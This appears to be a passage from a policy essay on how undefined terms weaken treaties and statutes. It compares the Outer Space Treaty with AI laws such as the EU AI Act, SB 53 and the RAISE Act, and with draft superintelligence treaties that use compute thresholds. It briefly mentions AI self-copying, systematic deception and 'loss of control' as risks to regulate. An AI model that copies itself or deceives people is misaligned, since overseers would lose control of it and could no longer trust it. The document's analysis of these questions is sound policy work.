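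Other writers who connect the treaty with AI mainly ask who is responsible for harm. Lee (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons War Crimes and Accountability*, notes that the definition of an autonomous weapon is unsettled, then uses the treaty to approach responsibility for war crimes by these weapons. *Space AI* (2025) observes that space law does not mention AI, which leaves it unclear who is accountable for decisions algorithms make in orbit.

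### The warning step by step

The warning can be set out as four steps:

1. Negotiators leave a key term undefined.
2. No court or other body has the authority to settle its meaning.
3. The strongest parties adopt the reading that permits what they want to do.
4. Other parties follow, and the permissive reading becomes the normal one.

This describes fairly well how the accepted meaning of "peaceful" shifted, although military interests explain the militarization of space better than the missing definition does. A better example may be "national appropriation" of celestial bodies, which Article II prohibits but the treaty does not define. According to Sandler's *Governing Outer Space* (2025), the United States passed a law in 2015 allowing its citizens to own resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg passed a similar one in 2017. The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles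 for activity on the Moon, then endorsed this reading of Article II as allowing resource extraction. They had 59 signatories when Sandler wrote and 76 by October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race* (2026).

Unlike a spy satellite in orbit, a mine on the Moon would fall within the rule that states are reinterpreting. But Russia and several developing countries regard such mining as appropriation, and Sandler doubts that the American reading of the rule has become binding custom.

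How much of this would happen with AI depends on whether the rules are in a treaty or a domestic statute.

An AI treaty would probably contain at least one loose term, because precision has drawbacks. Finke considers what should have to happen before states relax a limit on AI training, and finds that unambiguous conditions tend to be less accurate. A fixed date is clear, but it will arrive whether or not AI has become safer. "Sufficient progress in safety research" is closer to what governments care about, but they could argue for years about whether it had happened. Legislators have the same difficulty when they write statutes, but they can correct a bad definition by passing an amendment that binds everyone under their jurisdiction, whereas an amendment to the Outer Space Treaty binds only the states that accept it.

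The largest difference is that space law has had almost no court rulings or regulatory guidance to settle what its terms mean. If a case depends on an undefined word in a statute, a court has to decide what the word means, and a regulator can often issue guidance before that. Article IX of the treaty requires states to consult others before causing "harmful interference" with their activities, but *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024) reports that the term was still "untested in any legal proceeding" 57 years after the treaty opened for signature.

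A treaty can, however, have a body that interprets it. The START I treaty on nuclear arms created a commission of American and Soviet (later Russian) officials, who normally met several times a year and resolved compliance questions by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, diplomacy and the commission resolved the disputes that arose. The recent record on AI is less promising. On 29 September 2026, the heads of large AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

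Governments and companies can both be expected to interpret vague terms in whatever way suits them. Under a treaty with no body to interpret it, the United States and China would each judge their own compliance. A company doesn't have the final say on whether it complies with a statute, because a regulator may take it to court and win. Vague wording can still help the company, since courts often resolve real doubt about a criminal law in favour of the accused.

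If enough states act on a permissive reading of a treaty, they can change what it means, whereas a statute's meaning doesn't normally change because many companies ignore it. Standards such as "reasonable care" are a partial exception, because courts may look at what is customary in an industry. If every AI company skipped the same safety test, a court might find it harder to call one of them unreasonable.

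So the warning applies mainly to an AI treaty that nobody has authority to interpret. It has much less force against a statute, but it still has some, because a court may take years to rule on a term and companies now release new models every few months.

### The case for leaving terms vague

There might have been no treaty if states had needed to agree on a definition of "peaceful" in 1967. *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty was a strategically calculated move*, published in The Space Review, defends deliberate ambiguity, which means leaving wording open so that parties who disagree can all sign. It argues that states are reluctant to limit technologies they may later want, so an open-ended text could attract the major powers and keep them in as their interests changed. It credits the treaty with making possible the International Space Station and the later agreements on rescuing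 astronauts and registering spacecraft.

The negotiating record supports part of this, since states signed knowing that they disagreed about what "peaceful" meant. But the article infers the drafters' strategy mostly from a general theory of how states pursue power. It also concedes that weak enforcement leaves powerful states free to act. This makes the treaty's survival less impressive, because states have little reason to leave an agreement that they can interpret as they like.

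This defence also differs from Harding's, because Harding admired how little the treaty tried to cover, whereas The Space Review defends its loose wording. An agreement can be narrow without being vague. The treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, for example, is narrow and mostly clear. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* recommends separate AI agreements on particular problems, such as autonomous weapons, because countries have less to bargain over when the subject is small.

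Critics of the treaty reply that vagueness only postpones disagreements. Ely Sandler, a research fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue. But big hurdles loom* (2026) that undefined terms had made the treaty's provisions "essentially legally meaningless". That overstates the problem with the ban on weapons of mass destruction. One of his better examples is a related convention that makes states liable for collisions in orbit if they are at fault. Fault is almost impossible to prove because nobody has agreed what standard of care a satellite operator owes.

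Michelle Hanlon, who directs a space law centre at the University of Mississippi, made a similar complaint in October 2026 about the duty to act with "due regard" for other states. According to the Harvard Crimson, she said the duty has no "bright line rules" and that this rewards whoever arrives first. A country that reached the ice at the Moon's south pole could tell rivals to stay 30 kilometres away, arguing that their landings would kick up dust.

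Neither critic was talking about "peaceful purposes". Sandler wants regular conferences where the parties would agree on what the treaty's terms mean, as they do under many environmental treaties. His opening agenda is space traffic, supervision of private companies, liability and information sharing. He leaves military questions for later, and even then suggests clarifying "weapons of mass destruction" and the "placement" of weapons, not "peaceful". He also admits that such conferences work by consensus. A single government could therefore block a definition, and a definition of "peaceful" would be an obvious candidate.

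A treaty that is ambiguous when signed can be clarified later. The 1992 climate convention has accumulated a large body of guidance through its annual conferences, while the space treaty has barely changed. Finke suggests a similar process for AI, in which states would limit training for a fixed period and set up an organization that later specifies when development can safely resume. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation made the same basic point to Quartz, arguing that leaders need both rules and a body that can adjust them. Such a body seems a better answer to uncertainty about AI than a vague term alone, provided it can reach decisions.

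### Whether clear lines make arms control last

Research on arms control suggests that the technology matters at least as much as the drafting. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because a state that reveals enough to prove it is complying may also expose secrets and so weaken its security. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that agreements are most likely to succeed when the controlled technology is not widely used across the economy and inspectors can tell it from civilian technology.

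AI in general meets neither condition, so the paper predicts that attempts to control it will fail. It gives a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a better chance, because such a project would probably look different from ordinary AI work and nothing in the economy would yet depend on it. If this is right, a definition helps when it follows a difference that inspectors can observe, but it cannot create that difference. Senator Gore made much the same objection in 1962 to a non-military rule for space.

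Clear terms are not enough to keep an agreement in force either. The New START treaty set numerical limits on American and Russian nuclear warheads and had its own commission for disputes. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The dispute that undermined the treaty was about the war, not the meaning of its terms. Both governments said they would still respect the limits, Wasil and colleagues report, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which recommends nuclear policy as a template for AI, notes that the treaty expired in February 2026.

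## How AI laws and draft treaties define their terms

Recent AI laws usually define their main terms. The EU defines an "AI system" in words, while California and New York define a "frontier model" by a numerical threshold.

### The EU's "AI system"

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines an AI system in one long sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements.

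| Element | How the guidelines explain it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based" | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum computers | No software |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Produces some output that no person has specified exactly | Only fully manual systems |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness" | May keep learning in use, but need not | Nothing |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Has goals that developers wrote down or that its behaviour reveals | Almost nothing |
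| "infers" how to generate outputs | Developers used machine learning, or methods that reason from encoded knowledge | Software that only follows fixed human rules, and some simple statistical systems |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad kinds of output, given as examples | Almost nothing |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Affects objects, data or other software | Almost nothing |

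The guidelines make "autonomy" easy to satisfy, although the term seems open to dispute because the Act sets no minimum level. A system that waits for a person to type in data still qualifies if it works out the answer itself. Whether a system meets the definition therefore depends almost entirely on whether it "infers". A spam filter trained on labelled emails infers, as does an old medical expert system that reasons from doctors' knowledge. A sales dashboard doesn't, nor does a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

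The guidelines exclude some systems that learn from data, on the ground that they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and treat many years of established use as a sign of this. They also exclude systems that speed up or approximate traditional methods, "such as linear or logistic regression". Banks have long used logistic regression to score loan applicants, and it learns from past examples much as the spam filter does. A lawyer could read this exclusion as covering all such scoring, or only regression that speeds up some other calculation. The Act treats credit scoring of individuals by an AI system as high-risk and attaches substantial duties to it, so the choice of reading affects what a bank must do.

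The guidelines are also inconsistent about search. They list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI, but exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves using hand-written rules.

The European Commission says that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible, that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It plans to update the guidelines as new cases arise. The Act sets no requirements for most systems that meet the definition, so the uncertainty about "infers" affects only the fairly small group of systems that are both technically borderline and used for something the Act regulates.

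### Frontier models and computing power

A compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic a computer does while training a model. One addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would use about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their maximum speed, would take about ten weeks to train it.

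California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The total includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A foundation model must have broad training data, general output and many possible uses. These criteria are loose, but few language models trained at this scale would fail to meet them. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

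The number in SB 53 determines which models the law covers, but some of the duties depend on undefined terms. For example, developers must report a "loss of control" that causes death or injury, and the law doesn't define that term.

New York's RAISE Act began with a broader definition. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as models produced by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the version signed in December 2025 included distilled models if the process cost more than $5 million. An amendment then replaced the whole text. The new wording, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety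 and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's definition almost exactly and omits distillation.

Governor Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm warns that both state laws could face a federal challenge because President Trump has directed agencies to contest state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

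The EU's AI Act has a separate category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of a model above this threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold to the category.

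### Draft treaties on superintelligence

The lowest limits are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The agreement would have states monitor training above 10^22 FLOP and ban training above 10^24, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model. MIRI's researchers chose low limits because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because they expect training methods to improve before any agreement takes effect.

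Superintelligence has been defined as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", including in a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, objects to this kind of definition in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. She argues that a ban defined by human extinction cannot apply until the extinction has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. This is slightly too strong, since a regulator could in principle prove that a system was able to cause extinction before it did so. Her objection still holds in practice because nobody has a reliable way to prove this.

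Both drafts presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector would need to prove only how much computing the developer used. That measurement would settle almost every case, and the definition of superintelligence would mostly explain why the limits exist.

Hernandez would rather ban measurable precursors, such as an AI's ability to copy itself or to deceive people systematically. She points to nuclear rules, including inspectors' benchmark of 8 kilograms of plutonium and the ban on tests with any explosive yield. The test ban is a weaker example than it looks, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 does not define a nuclear explosion. The "zero-yield" standard comes from governments' statements about the treaty, and the United States has accused Russia of failing to observe it.

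MIRI's researchers would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they note that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A ban on capabilities might therefore take effect only once the dangerous system existed. This is the best reason to limit compute instead, despite its faults as a measure.

### One model under five texts

Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million trains a general-purpose language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in the EU, California and New York. The table shows how each text would classify the model and what would change if the company trained it further or had made it by distillation.

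| Text | Status in December 2026 | Original model | After another 8 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning | If distilled from a model above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Presumed to have systemic risk | No change | No change |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not a frontier model | Frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Not a frontier model | Frontier model | Not a frontier model |
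| RAISE Act, as signed in 2025 | Repealed | Not a frontier model | Frontier model if later training counts and the computing cost exceeds $100 million | Frontier model if distillation cost more than $5 million |
| MIRI's draft | Proposal | Banned | Banned | Banned |

A chatbot built on the model would also be an AI system under the EU's definition, because its developers used machine learning. It would not be a superintelligence under MIRI's definition unless it could destroy humanity, but MIRI's draft would still prohibit training the model because the training is 30 times over the limit.

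The extra training brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold in both states. Suppose a second company had downloaded the original model and done that training. SB 53 counts the original computing as well as the later changes, so the result still appears to be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and neither company used that much alone. On one reading, the model has no frontier developer, and nobody has to report on it. On the other, the first company's computing counts toward the second company's total. Even with a precise threshold, the law is ambiguous about whose computing counts.

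The Commission's separate guidelines on general-purpose models address a similar problem. They treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The second company in the example uses well over a third.

### How a clear number goes wrong

As training becomes more efficient, developers can build more capable models each year without crossing a fixed compute threshold. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years after California set its threshold, a developer could use about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP to match the performance that required 10^26 FLOP at the start. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months,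 which implies a two-year efficiency gain of about 3 to 28 times. They measured performance by how well models predicted text, which leaves out much of what reinforcement learning has since added.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that MIRI's draft describes as near the frontier in 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the draft's estimate. That is less than half the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's.

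A threshold can also cover too many models. Sevilla and Roldán (2024) found that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and about 30 had passed that level by 2025. The EU's threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer at the frontier. It also misses efficient models that may be at the frontier but were trained with less compute.

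Developers can also exploit the rules for counting compute. Chips perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so a company might argue that each low-precision operation should count as only part of a standard one. MIRI's draft prevents this by counting the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Distillation is harder to deal with because a smaller model benefits from a larger one's training without using as much compute. Hernandez expects company lawyers to find such gaps, as they do in tax law.

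MIRI's researchers argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over what words mean, citing a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding that limit, and seismologists disagreed about how to estimate the explosions' size. The dispute was now about measurement instead of interpretation, which is still an improvement because better instruments can settle it.

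Finke points out that even a perfectly measured cap would not halt AI progress, because training data and algorithms would keep improving. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". Two researchers could easily disagree about what counts as "significantly", so the draft still relies on a vague term to keep its precise cap effective.

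### Measuring the model instead

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

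Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has N tokens, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

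Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit wouldn't go out of date just because training became more efficient. Developers can also forecast perplexity before a large training run better than they can forecast most abilities. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that prediction improves in a regular way as compute grows.

Kaplan nevertheless criticized the proposal in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last point follows from the first, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or proving theorems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company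 near the limit could therefore keep adding those skills, which makes perplexity a poor definition of "more capable than people", even though it is precise. The score also depends on the choice of test passages and on how the model divides text into tokens, so any agreement would have to fix both.

### Keeping definitions up to date

California's legislators decided against letting an official update the numerical thresholds in SB 53 as they become outdated. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the Legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can know in advance that they are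 covered and whether outsiders can check, and both considerations favour a numerical threshold over a descriptive definition.

New York's financial regulator will have broader powers. DWT reports that it can adopt rules "as needed" to implement the RAISE Act. Those rules could probably explain "loss of control", but they probably could not replace the 10^26 figure that the statute sets. The European Commission can amend its 10^25 threshold through secondary legislation, which the European Parliament or the member states can block.

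Agencies can usually revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, warned in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) that recent US Supreme Court decisions have made it easier to challenge agencies that interpret their powers broadly. A legislature that wants an agency to update the definition should therefore give it that power explicitly.

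Another option is to put specific bans beside the general term, as the Outer Space Treaty does for military bases on the Moon. The AI Act also bans specific practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. But these bans apply only to AI systems, so a company could escape one by showing that its software does not "infer". Specific bans protect best against a vague term when they do not depend on it, as the ban on lunar bases does not depend on the meaning of "peaceful".

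Official guidance is quicker to produce than legislation. The European Commission's guidance has settled many easy cases but leaves the hard ones to the Court of Justice.

MIRI's draft agreement would not create a court. A technical body would propose changes to the thresholds, and its director could make urgent changes immediately, for up to 30 days. After that, the changes would need approval from an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. The council could also arbitrate disputes, but its decisions require consensus, so a finding that China had broken the agreement would apparently need China's consent. Either government could then act on its own evidence by imposing sanctions or, in extreme cases, using force.

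The draft's rules work better for training that states declare in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP before it began, so a run could not go ahead if they disagreed about what the agreement allowed.
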